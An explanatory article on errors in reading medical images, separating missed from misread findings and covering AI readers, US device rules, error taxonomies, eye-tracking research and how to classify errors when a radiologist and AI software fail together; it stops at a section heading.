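# Overseeing AI that reads medical images: missed findings and misread findings

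## Two ways to get an image wrong, and what an AI reader adds

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), to find and assess disease. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret these images and send a written report to the doctor who asked for the examination. Hospitals and clinics carry out about a billion such examinations a year. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, put the everyday rate of errors and discrepancies at 3–5 per cent of the examinations radiologists report. A rate of 4 per cent would mean about 40 million errors and discrepancies a year.

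A radiologist can fail to notice an abnormality that is visible on the image, which is a missed finding, or notice something and judge it wrongly, which is a misread finding. Researchers call the first a perceptual error and the second an interpretive or cognitive error. Missed findings are more common, making up 60 to 80 per cent of errors in Brady's review.

An AI reader is software that does part of a radiologist's work. It analyses a medical image and outputs findings, their locations, scores or diagnoses. A radiologist normally still signs the report, so a hospital that buys an AI reader has to decide when she sees its output and how she should check it.

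### One chest radiograph, from opening to signature

A hypothetical 62-year-old man has a six-week cough, and his family doctor orders a chest X-ray. He has a small cancer at the top of his left lung, which appears on the image as a faint grey patch behind a rib. Brady reproduces a real X-ray of this sort, on which the radiologist did not report a cancer in the left upper lobe.

The radiologist opens the image on her workstation, next to the family doctor's request and any earlier films. She searches both lungs, the heart, the space between the lungs, the bones, and the corners of the image. If she does not notice the patch, the cancer is a missed finding, and her report will describe clear lungs.

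If she does notice it, she has to decide what it is. A patch like this can be a cancer, a scar from an old infection, a bit of pneumonia or two ribs crossing. She weighs the man's age, whether he smokes, and whether the patch appears on a film from three years ago. If it is a cancer and she calls it a scar, she has misread the finding. A radiologist can also misread something harmless as a sign of disease, for example by taking the shadow of a nipple for a lung nodule and sending a healthy person for a CT scan.

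Then she dictates, checks the text and signs. Even a correct report can fail the patient, because the family doctor may not grasp from the wording how serious the finding is. Brady treats that as a failure of communication, largely separate from how anyone read the image.

A missed cancer doesn't appear in the report, so the family doctor has nothing to question. If the radiologist sees the cancer but misreads it, the report usually includes a line such as "old scarring, left upper zone", and a doctor who knows that the patient never had a chest infection can ring to ask about it. But if the radiologist notices a shadow, dismisses it and writes nothing, the report looks the same as if the shadow had been missed.

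Not every disagreement is an error. A radiology report is an opinion reached by weighing evidence, and two careful radiologists can differ. Brady would keep "error" for cases the radiologist should have been able to get right, and prefers "discrepancy" for many of the rest.

### Sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and threshold

Researchers judge any reader, human or machine, by comparing its answers with what later tests show. In a hypothetical example, an AI reader looks for lung cancer on 1,000 chest radiographs, and 20 of the patients have the disease.

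| | AI shows a mark | AI is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer present | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No cancer | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 2 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls abnormal, here 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls normal, here 882 of 980, also 90 per cent. The two unmarked cancers are false negatives, and the 98 marks on healthy people are false positives.

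Although these figures sound good, only 18 of the 116 marks, about one in six, point to a cancer. Most of the people examined are healthy, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* makes the same point about uncommon diseases in general. If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used in a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients had cancer, it would produce 180 true marks and 80 false ones, and about seven marks in ten would be right. By contrast, the software is wrong in only 2 of the 884 cases it leaves unmarked in the table, and a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correctly unmarked cases in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

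An AI reader typically computes a score for each suspicious place and marks only those that score above a threshold, which the software's maker, or sometimes the hospital, chooses. With a higher threshold, the software in the example might mark 14 of the 20 cancers and 29 of the 980 healthy patients. Sensitivity would fall to 70 per cent, specificity would rise to 97 per cent, and about one marked patient in three would have cancer. The right threshold depends on how much harm finding a cancer late does compared with an unnecessary scan.

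A table like this does not distinguish the two kinds of human error. A radiologist who gives a false negative may have overlooked the cancer, or seen it and called it a scar. A department that knows only its sensitivity therefore does not know which error to guard against. A false positive is nearly always a misread finding, because the radiologist must have noticed something to call it abnormal.

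### What the software shows, and when

The simplest output is a mark, such as a box, outline or symbol, that points to a place on the image. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a tool of this type from DeepHealth that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Other tools attach a confidence score to a finding. The score is a probability only after calibration, so that about 80 in 100 findings with a score of 80 are real. Others sort cases into categories, such as urgent and routine, or into grades on a standard scale of suspicion.

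The newest tools draft report text. In June 2026 Aidoc obtained the FDA's Breakthrough Device status for software that drafts preliminary report text from a chest radiograph (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). This status brings priority review but is not an authorisation. The Australian company Harrison.ai announced the same status for its own drafting software in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Between those months, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI.

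The absence of any mark or warning is the hardest output to interpret. It can mean that the software found nothing, that the cancer scored just under the threshold, or that the software does not look for cancer at all. One chest X-ray tool from the company Lunit flags two urgent conditions, fluid around the lung and air that has escaped around it, according to the firm Innolitics' database of FDA clearances. If that tool raises no flag on the radiograph of the man with the cough, the radiologist learns nothing about his cancer.

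An AI reader can work before, during or after the human reading. The 2026 review article *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* gives examples of all three.

Software can sort the queue so that a radiologist opens the urgent images first. In one hospital deployment that the review cites, this shortened the mean time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for CT scans that showed a blood clot in the lungs. A separate simulation with chest X-rays also found shorter average times for critical findings, but the longest waits could grow unless the designers added safeguards. A sorting error delays the reading if a radiologist eventually reads every image, but if the software removes images it judges normal from the queue, no human will see the findings it missed.

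When AI is used during the reading, the radiologist sees its marks, scores or proposed diagnosis while she makes up her mind. In a study with 61 readers and 360 prostate MRI examinations, AI assistance raised the readers' sensitivity for significant cancers from 94.3 to 96.8 per cent and their specificity from 46.7 to 50.1 per cent. A change of threshold alone could not have improved both. The software also has the most influence on the radiologist at this stage, for better or worse, because its output can affect both where she looks and how she interprets what she sees.

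After the radiologist signs her report, the software can compare it with its own findings and raise an alert only where the two differ. For the man with the cough, the report would say the lungs are clear but the software would mark the left upper lobe, so she would open the image again. She has already searched the image unaided, so a wrong output cannot have distorted her first look, although she may grow less careful over the years if she relies on the alert.

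### Second readers and the pull of a machine's answer

Hospitals checked one reader against another long before they had AI. In double reading, which many breast-screening programmes use, two readers assess the same image, with or without knowing each other's opinion. When they disagree about whether to recall a woman for more tests, the case usually goes to arbitration, where one or more further readers decide, though some programmes hold a consensus discussion instead. An AI reader can replace one of the two readers or be added after both. In one programme that the review describes, an arbitrator examined cases that both humans had passed as normal but the AI had flagged. This step found between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women, with few additional recalls.

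Screening programmes learn about some of their failures from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one, often because the woman has found a lump. The readers may have overlooked the cancer or seen it and judged it harmless, but it may also have been invisible or absent when she had her mammogram. Someone has to review the old images to find out whether the readers made an error.

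Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it. Researchers measure it in reader studies, where clinicians read a fixed set of images under different conditions. In a mammography reader study that the review cites, trainees judged about 80 per cent of cases correctly when the AI output was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The bias can occur whether the AI marks a finding or marks nothing. Smithsonian magazine uses a separate term, automation complacency, for trust in a machine that has overlooked something. It quotes the radiologist Nina Kottler, who describes both bias and complacency as AI changing a radiologist's level of suspicion without her realising it.

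### The same split in US device rules

US regulators divide this software roughly by whether it addresses missed or misread findings, and the online federal regulations (eCFR) give each type its own section. Detection software (CADe, for computer-aided detection) addresses missed findings. It is meant to "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct the clinicians' attention" to parts of an image, and it may not recommend a diagnosis. Diagnosis software (CADx), which addresses misread findings, helps to characterise a lesion as suspicious for cancer and leaves the decision to the clinician. Triage software (CADt) alerts clinicians to urgent images without marking a place on them or removing any case from the queue. A fourth type, CADe/x, combines detection and diagnosis.

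Makers of triage software must show that it triages effectively, for instance that clinicians get to urgent images sooner. Makers of detection or diagnosis software must show that it improves clinicians' own performance. Its labelling must also describe the intended reading protocol, which makes the labelling a sensible first document for a hospital to request. These categories are based on the software's task, though, and tasks don't correspond exactly to types of human error. For example, a detection mark on a healthy patient's image can lead a radiologist to misread a normal structure that she would otherwise have passed over.

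The FDA recently defended the division between detection and diagnosis. Harrison.ai had petitioned for a partial exemption from the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows before sale that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the terms in the Federal Register (2025), one earlier clearance for detection, diagnosis or combined software would have made the exemption available for all three. The agency refused in April 2026 because the methods for evaluating a detection task differ from those for evaluating a diagnostic score on a finding the user has picked out, Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A final order of 17 September kept premarket review for all four types, according to 康 (2026) in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*.

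These errors matter more as the number of devices grows. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) records 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September 2026. The vendor RT Medical counted 1,164 radiology devices up to the end of March, and the two companies' figures imply another 66 by the end of June, for a total of about 1,230. That total includes software that guides image capture or measures things on images, and the FDA warns that its list is incomplete.

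Harrison.ai also argued in its petition that radiologists readily detect changes in such software that could affect its safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA disagreed, noting that on a screening mammogram a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. This is a particular problem for misread findings. If the AI marks a patch that the radiologist overlooked, she can examine it at once. But if it gives a low score to a patch she already believes is cancer, it shows her nothing new, and she may need an older film, a CT scan or a tissue sample to settle the question. Anyone setting up oversight of an AI reader therefore has to decide whether a human should check it differently for missed findings and for misread ones.

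## How to tell which kind of error occurred

Suppose the radiologist reported clear lungs for the man with the cough, and eight months later a CT scan shows a cancer at the top of his left lung. A colleague who now knows where to look finds the grey patch behind the rib on the old radiograph. The report does not mention the patch, so the department cannot tell whether the radiologist overlooked it or noticed it and dismissed it.

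Radiologists have sorted such errors for decades, mostly at conferences where they review problem cases. They have several classification schemes, and each separates missed findings from misread ones differently.

### The schemes in use

Renfrew and colleagues (1992) classified 182 cases from conferences between August 1986 and October 1990. They counted 126 "perceptual errors" (69 per cent) and 56 mishaps, meaning complications and failures of communication. The perceptual errors included 64 false negatives, 15 false positives and 47 misclassifications, in which the radiologist noticed something and put it in the wrong category. Only the false negatives, 35 per cent of all cases, could be missed findings. Because Renfrew's group used "perceptual" more broadly than Brady, their 69 per cent is not directly comparable with the 60 to 80 per cent that Brady gives for perceptual errors.

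Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, expanded this into twelve types, using 1,269 errors from conferences at a US Army medical centre. According to the online reference Radiopaedia, their scheme is now the most widely accepted. Eleven of the types each account for a share of the errors, and the twelfth covers complications, mostly of procedures.

| Type | What went wrong | Share of errors |
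|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The radiologist did not report a visible abnormality | 42% |
| Satisfaction of search | She found one abnormality and stopped looking for others | 22% |
| Faulty reasoning | She noticed the abnormality and gave it the wrong cause | 9% |
| Location | The abnormality lay outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image | 7% |
| Satisfaction of report | She relied on an earlier report | 6% |
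| Prior examination | She did not consult earlier images | 5% |
| Lack of knowledge | She noticed the finding but did not know what it meant | 3% |
| History | The clinical information was wrong or incomplete | 2% |
| Technique | A poor image hid the abnormality | 2% |
| Complacency | She over-read a finding | 1% |
| Poor communication | A correct report did not reach the referring doctor | 0.08% |

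The list mixes an outcome, "under-reading", with explanations for that outcome, such as "satisfaction of search" and "prior examination", which makes it hard to say how many of these errors were missed findings. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, add the misses that have a listed explanation to those that don't and get 84 per cent. Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, regroup the same figures into errors of data, analysis and communication, and split analysis into detection and characterisation. Their detection errors add up to 70 per cent and their characterisation errors to 13. The 14-point difference in missed findings comes from errors of location, history and prior examination, which Iannessi and colleagues count as data errors.

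A department can record the kind of error in one field and its cause in another. Itri, Tappouni and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamentals of Diagnostic Error in Imaging*, argue that error categories show trends but give too little information about causes to suggest a remedy. In one of their examples, a radiologist missed a clot in a leg vein on an abdominal CT scan. The patient went home and came back two days later with a clot in the lungs. The quality officer told the committee that the radiologist "just didn't see" it and that the department had told its radiologists to check more thoroughly. But the radiologist was covering more than one hospital, and a phone call had interrupted his search before he reached the blood vessels. His report template was already filled in, so it looked as if he had checked them. The request mentioned pain under the right ribs, which drew his attention to the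 liver, and the clot appeared only on the last few images.

In another of their cases, a resident on night duty reported no bleeding for a patient whose new head CT showed extensive bleeding. The resident was covering two hospitals whose workstations displayed new scans on opposite monitors, and had read the patient's old, normal scan by mistake. This would count as a missed finding under any of the schemes, but nothing was wrong with the resident's perception, and the hospitals needed to make their displays match.

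### Radiologists often look straight at what they miss

Eye-tracking research exposed a deeper problem with the simple split. In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest radiographs for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancers. When a clinician failed to report a nodule, the researchers checked where he or she had looked. If the gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, about three centimetres on a screen at arm's length, they called the failure a search error. If it did, they called the failure a recognition error when the gaze stayed for less than 600 milliseconds and a decision error when it stayed longer, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019).

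About 30 per cent of the failures were search errors, 25 per cent recognition errors and 45 per cent decision errors. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report similar proportions from various later studies. So in about 70 per cent of the failures the clinician had looked at the nodule, and in nearly half had looked long enough to take it in.

When a radiologist considers a nodule and rejects it, she has misread it, but her department will record a miss because her report doesn't mention it. Waite and colleagues point out that only search and recognition errors are strictly perceptual, yet researchers usually call every omission "perceptual" because they have no eye-tracking data. The usual estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of errors are perceptual therefore probably overstates how often radiologists fail to notice a finding. If 70 of 100 errors were omissions,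 and 45 per cent of those omissions were decision errors, only about 40 of the 100 would be true missed findings. This is a rough guide at best, because the 45 per cent comes from lung nodules on chest radiographs.

The proportions change with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of research on scans made up of many slices, cites a chest CT study that found relatively few decision errors. In virtual colonoscopy, where the reader moves through a computer model of the bowel, most errors were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. A CT scan also gives the radiologist far more to search. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists covered on average only 26.7 per cent of the lung tissue. Individual radiologists looked near as few as 86 and as many as 143 of the 157 nodules.

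The 600-millisecond rule is also crude. Waite and colleagues give limits from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the type of image, so a 700-millisecond gaze could indicate either a recognition error or a decision error. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in images with several abnormalities, argues against any single limit because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

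A long gaze also doesn't prove that the radiologist made a conscious decision. *256 Shades of gray* (Bruno, 2017) cites a study in which radiologists kept looking back at areas that contained abnormalities they had not consciously detected. Some of the 45 per cent may be cases like that, in which the radiologist would honestly say she had noticed nothing.

Radiologists can also look at something without noticing it. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans for nodules, the last of which had a picture of a gorilla inserted in it. Twenty of them did not notice the gorilla. These twenty spent an average of nearly six seconds on the five slices where it appeared, and their eyes rested on the gorilla itself for about a third of a second. The gorilla is a poor model of an unexpected tumour, because gorillas don't occur in lungs.

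Asking the radiologist where she looked would not help much. Wu and Wolfe also describe a study in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. The participants were not radiologists reading scans, but there is little reason to expect a radiologist to remember where she looked on an X-ray from eight months ago.

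### Hindsight, uncertainty and the radiologist's criterion

All of these schemes assume that the abnormality was visible, but the person who judges this usually knows the eventual diagnosis. Brady cites a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues of earlier mammograms from women with breast cancer. Readers who did not know the outcome found evidence of cancer on 41 per cent of the mammograms, and readers who did know found it on 75 per cent. If a department lets someone who knows the diagnosis decide what was visible, it could record nearly twice as many errors as a blind reading would support.

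A blind reading largely solves this problem. The department can mix the old image into a batch of others, normal and abnormal, and ask several colleagues to report on them all with only the information the first radiologist had. If four out of five mention the patch, it was plainly visible. If only one does, most of the radiologist's peers would have missed it too, and the department will learn little from blaming her.

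Bruno raises a more basic objection, that many so-called errors are cases where no one could have known the answer. He shows a CT image of bowel that looks thickened, which could equally be due to poor blood supply, infection or inflammatory bowel disease. Radiologists usually define an error as a departure from what their peers agree on, and the peers reach that agreement once they know the outcome. When radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read abdominal CT scans without knowing the outcome, they disagreed with each other, and with their own earlier readings, on between a quarter and a third of the scans. (Bruno reports that they disagreed with each other more often than with themselves, and Brady reports the reverse.) Bruno adds that pathologists, whose findings often settle these questions, also disagree when they re-examine the same specimens.

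This is a good reason to have a category for cases without a clear answer, but the rest can still be sorted. Bruno's own paper includes a chest radiograph on which a skilled specialist twice missed a swallowed coin in the gullet, and nobody would attribute that error to uncertainty in the image.

Iannessi and colleagues borrow an alternative from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. In their model the radiologist implicitly asks two questions. How plausible is cancer, given what I see? And how plausible must it be before I act? The answer to the first follows from Bayes' rule:

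p(H|D) ∝ p(D|H) × p(H)

Here p(H|D) is the probability of cancer given the image, p(D|H) is the probability of such an image if the patient has cancer, and p(H) is the probability of cancer before anyone looks at the image. The answer to the second question is her criterion, which depends on how much she minds missing a cancer compared with sending a healthy person for a scan.

Suppose a patch like the one behind the rib is eight times as common in people with lung cancer as in people without it. If 2 per cent of patients have cancer, the patch raises the probability to about 14 per cent. In a specialist clinic where 20 per cent have cancer, it raises the probability to about 67 per cent. A radiologist who mentions a patch only when cancer is at least 20 per cent likely would leave it out in the first setting and report it in the second, though she sees the same thing both times. On this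 view, her omission is a consequence of avoiding false alarms. If her department punishes omissions, she will lower her threshold and recall more healthy people.

The model explains a good deal, including why an omission after a long gaze is so hard to classify. But a radiologist can apply a criterion only to evidence that has reached her. If she never scrolled to the slice with the nodule, she would have missed it however cautious she was. Iannessi and colleagues separate detection from characterisation in their own scheme, which they call over-simplified but practical. Their model is most useful for misread findings, where it directs attention to what the radiologist knew about the patient and how much she feared each kind of mistake.

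### A procedure for human errors

A department could put these points together as follows.

1. Establish what the patient had, and how firmly anyone knows it. A biopsy or an operation is strong evidence. If there is only a second radiologist's opinion, record a discrepancy, not an error.
2. Ask several colleagues to read the original image blind, among others, with the original clinical information. Write down how many report the finding. If none does, record it as not visible at the time and stop.
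3. Search the original report for any sign that the radiologist noticed the finding, such as a measurement, a comparison with an older film or a phrase like "old scarring". If there is one, record a misread finding.
4. If there is no such sign, record the finding as unreported. Check whether she opened the image or slice, and ask her what she remembers. Call it a probable miss or a probable misreading only if this evidence points clearly one way, and otherwise leave it unresolved.
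5. If she reported an abnormality that was not there, record a misread finding and mark it as a false positive, so that it does not get mixed up with misread cancers.
6. Record the cause separately, for example an interruption, a missing history or a confusing display.

Suppose that three of five blind readers report the patch on the film of the man with the cough, but the original report says only "lungs clear" and the radiologist doesn't remember the film. The department should record that the radiologist did not report a visible finding, and mark the kind of error as unresolved. Many omissions will end up this way, and marking them as unresolved is more honest than classing them as perceptual errors. Blind reading takes several people's time, so a department may want to keep it for serious errors and a random sample of the others.

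Two people should classify each error independently, because radiologists don't agree very well on the type. In *From Revisions to Insights*, Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 Turbo compare 50 computer-generated pairs of draft and final brain-imaging reports. The model listed 149 discrepancies, and three neuroradiologists sorted each one as perceptual, interpretive, typographic or other. Their agreement was 0.34 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all three chose the same type for only 59 discrepancies. The radiologists saw only text. A real case might be easier to classify because it has images and a clinical history, or harder because it may lack a neat written correction, which tends to make clear what the first reader got wrong.

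Radiologists can disagree even on whether there is an error. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), 12 radiologists searched report text for errors, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.02 to 0.66. With agreement this low, if the share of a department's errors classed as missed findings falls from 65 to 60 per cent in a year, the only change may be in who classifies them.

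### When the AI made the error

An AI reader's errors are in one respect easier to examine than a radiologist's, even though it has no gaze to track, because the maker may be able to recover the score the software gave each suspicious place. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the software left the man's cancer unmarked. If the patch scored 47, the software had picked it out, and a slightly lower threshold would have produced a mark. If it scored 2, or had no score at all, the detection itself failed, and lowering the threshold would only add false alarms. The hospital should first check that the software was meant to detect lung cancer, since otherwise leaving the cancer unmarked was not an error.

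Errors by general-purpose models that answer in words need more categories. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on 50 difficult images in August 2025, asking for one diagnosis per image. Board-certified radiologists scored 83 per cent, trainees 45 per cent and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30 per cent. Those models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The paper's taxonomy of errors, which radiologists and cognitive psychologists drew up from the models' written reasoning, should stay useful for longer.

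It lists three kinds of perceptual error. Under-detection means that the model's reasoning leaves out something visible. On an X-ray of the urinary tract, GPT-5 did not mention that the end of one ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, was ballooning into the bladder. Over-detection means that the model describes something the image does not contain. In the same case, GPT-5 reported cysts in both kidneys, which were normal, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. Mislocalisation means that the model identifies the right abnormality but puts it in the wrong place. GPT-5 found a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not recognise that it was in the right atrium of the heart.

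Two more types of error involve interpretation. In misinterpretation, the model describes the finding correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. For example, GPT-5 noted a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of a dislocation of the joint at the collarbone's outer end. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis without considering others. In a case of Joubert syndrome, an inherited brain malformation, GPT-5 gave a different diagnosis based on one feature and added that no further explanation was needed.

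The last type, findings-summary discordance, is a failure of communication. GPT-5 described over-inflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm on a chest X-ray and then called the X-ray normal. The text reports the abnormality but the conclusion contradicts it, so this is neither a missed finding nor a misread one. Human reports can contain the same fault. *RadCoT* (2026), a study of errors in radiology reports, includes a similar category and gives the example of a liver cyst that appears in the findings but not in the conclusion. This type is the easiest to catch because a reviewer can compare the two parts of the report without opening the image.

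Over-detection by AI fits poorly into the categories used for human errors. A radiologist who reports a lung nodule that isn't there has usually misjudged something real, such as a nipple shadow. The kidney cysts GPT-5 reported corresponded to nothing that radiologists could find in the image. A hospital that records both as false positives would mix two faults with different remedies. Better clinical information might have prevented the radiologist's error, but it seems unlikely to reliably stop a model from describing cysts in normal kidneys.

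A model's written reasoning may not be a reliable record of what it extracted from an image. If the text doesn't mention the ballooning ureter, the model may have failed to extract it, or may have extracted it and left it out. The discordant chest X-ray shows that the text and the answer can disagree completely. The form of the question can also make a model appear to have misread an image. In one case GPT-5's reasoning identified two abnormal joins between the bones of a foot, but its answer gave only one, probably because the researchers had asked for a single diagnosis. Datta and colleagues call the patterns of bias they found observed tendencies, not established mechanisms, and their taxonomy is based on examples from a small sample.

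In the same study, GPT-5 took about six times as long at high reasoning effort as at low effort, but its accuracy rose only from 25 to 26 per cent. If the model had extracted the right features and only reasoned badly about them, one might expect more reasoning to help more. This is weak evidence that it failed to extract the right features, since it could also have lacked the medical knowledge.

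A hospital can learn more about an error by changing the input than by reading the model's explanation. It can point to the lesion and ask the model again. If the diagnosis is now right, the original error was probably one of detection. If it is still wrong, the model cannot interpret the finding even when told where it is. The hospital can also cover the lesion and repeat the original question. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on the lesion, even if the model's explanation cited it. Each test needs several runs, because the models in the study did not always give the same answer. GPT-5's scores agreed across three runs with a kappa of about 0.64, and those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 agreed no better than chance. For the same reason, the hospital should save the output that the radiologist saw, because the model may never produce it again.

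### When the human and the AI fail together

When a radiologist works with an AI reader, an error has to be classified twice, once for the AI and once for the radiologist, and the two classifications can differ. The table shows four possible errors in the case of the man with the cough.

| What happened | The AI's error | The radiologist's error | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI marks the cancer and she dismisses it | None | Misread finding | Whether she viewed the mark before signing |
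| The AI is silent and she does not look there | Missed finding | Missed finding | Whether she knew of the silence while she searched |
| The AI marks the wrong place, and he does have cancer | Missed finding and a false positive | Missed finding, if she does not report the cancer | Where the mark was and where the tumour is |
| The AI marks the right place with the wrong label | Misread finding | Misread finding, if she accepts the label | What she thought before she saw the label |

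When the AI marks a cancer and the radiologist overrules it, the error is hers. It is a misreading even if she would never have noticed the patch on her own, because the mark showed it to her. If the mark appeared only in a window she never opened, however, the finding was missed, and the hospital should check how the software displays marks. Frequent false marks may also cause a misreading. In the example of 1,000 radiographs, only 18 of 116 marks pointed to a cancer. A radiologist who has dismissed dozens of false marks in a month has learned to dismiss them, so the department would be unwise to record only "faulty reasoning" as the cause.

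When neither the AI nor the radiologist reports a patch, both seem to have missed it. The AI's error can safely be labeled a missed finding if its score for that location was close to zero. The radiologist's label depends on what she did and when. She may have searched and found nothing before seeing the AI's result, in which case the two errors were separate. If she saw the result first, she may have searched less carefully because of it. She may also have noticed the patch, been unsure about it and dismissed it because the AI hadn't flagged it, which would make hers a misread finding. A time stamp showing when the AI's result appeared can rule out its influence in the first case, but it can't distinguish between the other two.

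A mark in the wrong place is the error most likely to go unnoticed. Suppose the AI marks a harmless shadow at the bottom of a man's right lung, but he has cancer at the top of the left. A hospital that counts by patient will record a success, because the AI flagged a man who has cancer. If the radiologist correctly dismisses the shadow but overlooks the cancer, the hospital will record that the AI was right and that she overruled it, although she was right about the mark and both of them missed the tumour. If she instead orders a CT scan because of the mark, the scan will find the cancer by luck. The AI still missed it, and would miss a similar cancer in a patient with no misleading shadow. To catch this error, the hospital has to compare the position of each mark with the position of the disease, and decide beforehand how close counts as correct.

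When the AI marks the patch and labels it "scar, low suspicion", it has detected the cancer but misread it. If the radiologist agrees, she has misread it too. If she had not noticed the patch until the AI marked it, the mark helped her find it, but the label then led her to dismiss it. If she had already written "possible cancer, suggest CT" and then changed it, the label turned a correct reading into an error. We can distinguish these cases only if she records her first opinion before the label appears.

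## What error audits found

Researchers have counted radiologists' errors since the 1940s, with seemingly contradictory results. In experiments, radiologists fail to report disease on about 30 per cent of abnormal films, but in daily practice their error rate is 3 to 5 per cent. A hospital needs a baseline to tell whether an AI reader has changed anything, and it has to know where these figures came from before using either one.

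### The tuberculosis films

In a study published in 1947, American researchers compared four film formats for mass tuberculosis screening. They X-rayed about 1,200 people at a Veterans' Administration institution in each format, and five experts independently read each set of films. Yerushalmy (1947) analysed the results in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*. On the 1,256 full-size films, one expert found 50 people with signs of tuberculosis and another found 100.

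One of the five readers identified 59 people as positive on the full-size films, then missed 24 to 30 per cent of them on each of the other formats. The formats may not have caused most of these misses, because when he reread the full-size films some months later, he found that his first reading had missed 22 per cent of the people he now called positive.

Yerushalmy therefore counted people as positive only if at least three of the five experts had called their full-size film positive, which left 61 people. He counted a format as missing one of these people only if at least three experts called that person negative on it. By this measure, each of the other formats missed 10 per cent. Most of the errors that had seemed to come from poor film came from one reader's inconsistency, and an audit that treats a single radiologist as the standard can overstate the number of errors in the same way.

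L. H. Garland, a radiologist in California, spent the next decade bringing such results to his colleagues' attention. He recalled that a friend, a professor of radiology, hoped he would stop because the findings were bad for morale. In 1949 Garland reported an error rate of 33 per cent on films that contained an abnormality, measured against the consensus of a group of experts, according to *A Review of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Farooq and colleagues, 2020). By 1959 he was reporting that radiologists passed 30 per cent of abnormal films as normal and called 2 per cent of normal films abnormal. They also contradicted their own earlier readings about 20 per cent of the time.

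These experiments could not separate missed findings from misread ones, because the researchers counted only how often a reader called a film positive.

### How 30 per cent and 4 per cent fit together

The two rates have different denominators. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 chest radiographs, 70 of which show disease, and makes errors at the same rates as Garland's readers. She fails to report disease on 30 per cent of the 70 abnormal films, or 21, and reports disease on 2 per cent of the 930 healthy films, or about 19. Her 40 errors are 4 per cent of all the films, but her error rate on the abnormal films alone is 30 per cent.

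In general:

E = a × m + (1 − a) × f

Here E is the error rate over all films, a is the share of films that are abnormal, m is the share of abnormal films she calls normal, and f is the share of normal films she calls abnormal. With m at 30 per cent and f at 2 per cent, E is between 3 and 5 per cent when roughly 4 to 11 per cent of films are abnormal.

That range suits a screening clinic better than a hospital, where many patients get scans because they are already ill. If 300 of the 1,000 films were abnormal, the same radiologist would make 104 errors, or 10.4 per cent. The different denominators therefore explain only part of the gap.

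Part of the remaining gap between error rates in experiments and in daily practice arises because experiments use hard cases. Francis Weber, then chief of the US Tuberculosis Control Division, pointed out in 1947 that the lesions in the film-reading studies were subtle and very small. A broken thigh bone is much harder to overlook. The daily rate also depends on colleagues noticing errors. One of the figures behind it, 3 to 3.5 per cent, comes from RADPEER, a US scheme in which radiologists grade a colleague's earlier report, usually while reading a new scan of the same patient. If both radiologists overlook the same nodule, the scheme records an agreement.

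In the worked example, 19 of the 40 errors were misread findings in the form of false alarms on healthy people. In screening, false alarms can far outnumber unreported cancers. Kundel, in *How To Minimize Perceptual Error and Maximize Expertise in Medical Imaging*, estimated that readers miss about 25 per cent of the cancers recorded on lung and breast screening images and falsely report cancer in about 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 10 of whom have a visible cancer, that gives two or three unreported cancers and about 50 false reports. Many of the 50 would be reasonable calls, since a doubtful shadow deserves another look. But a department that counts them as errors will conclude that misreading is its main problem, while one that leaves them out will probably conclude that missed findings are.

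### Where "60 to 80 per cent" comes from

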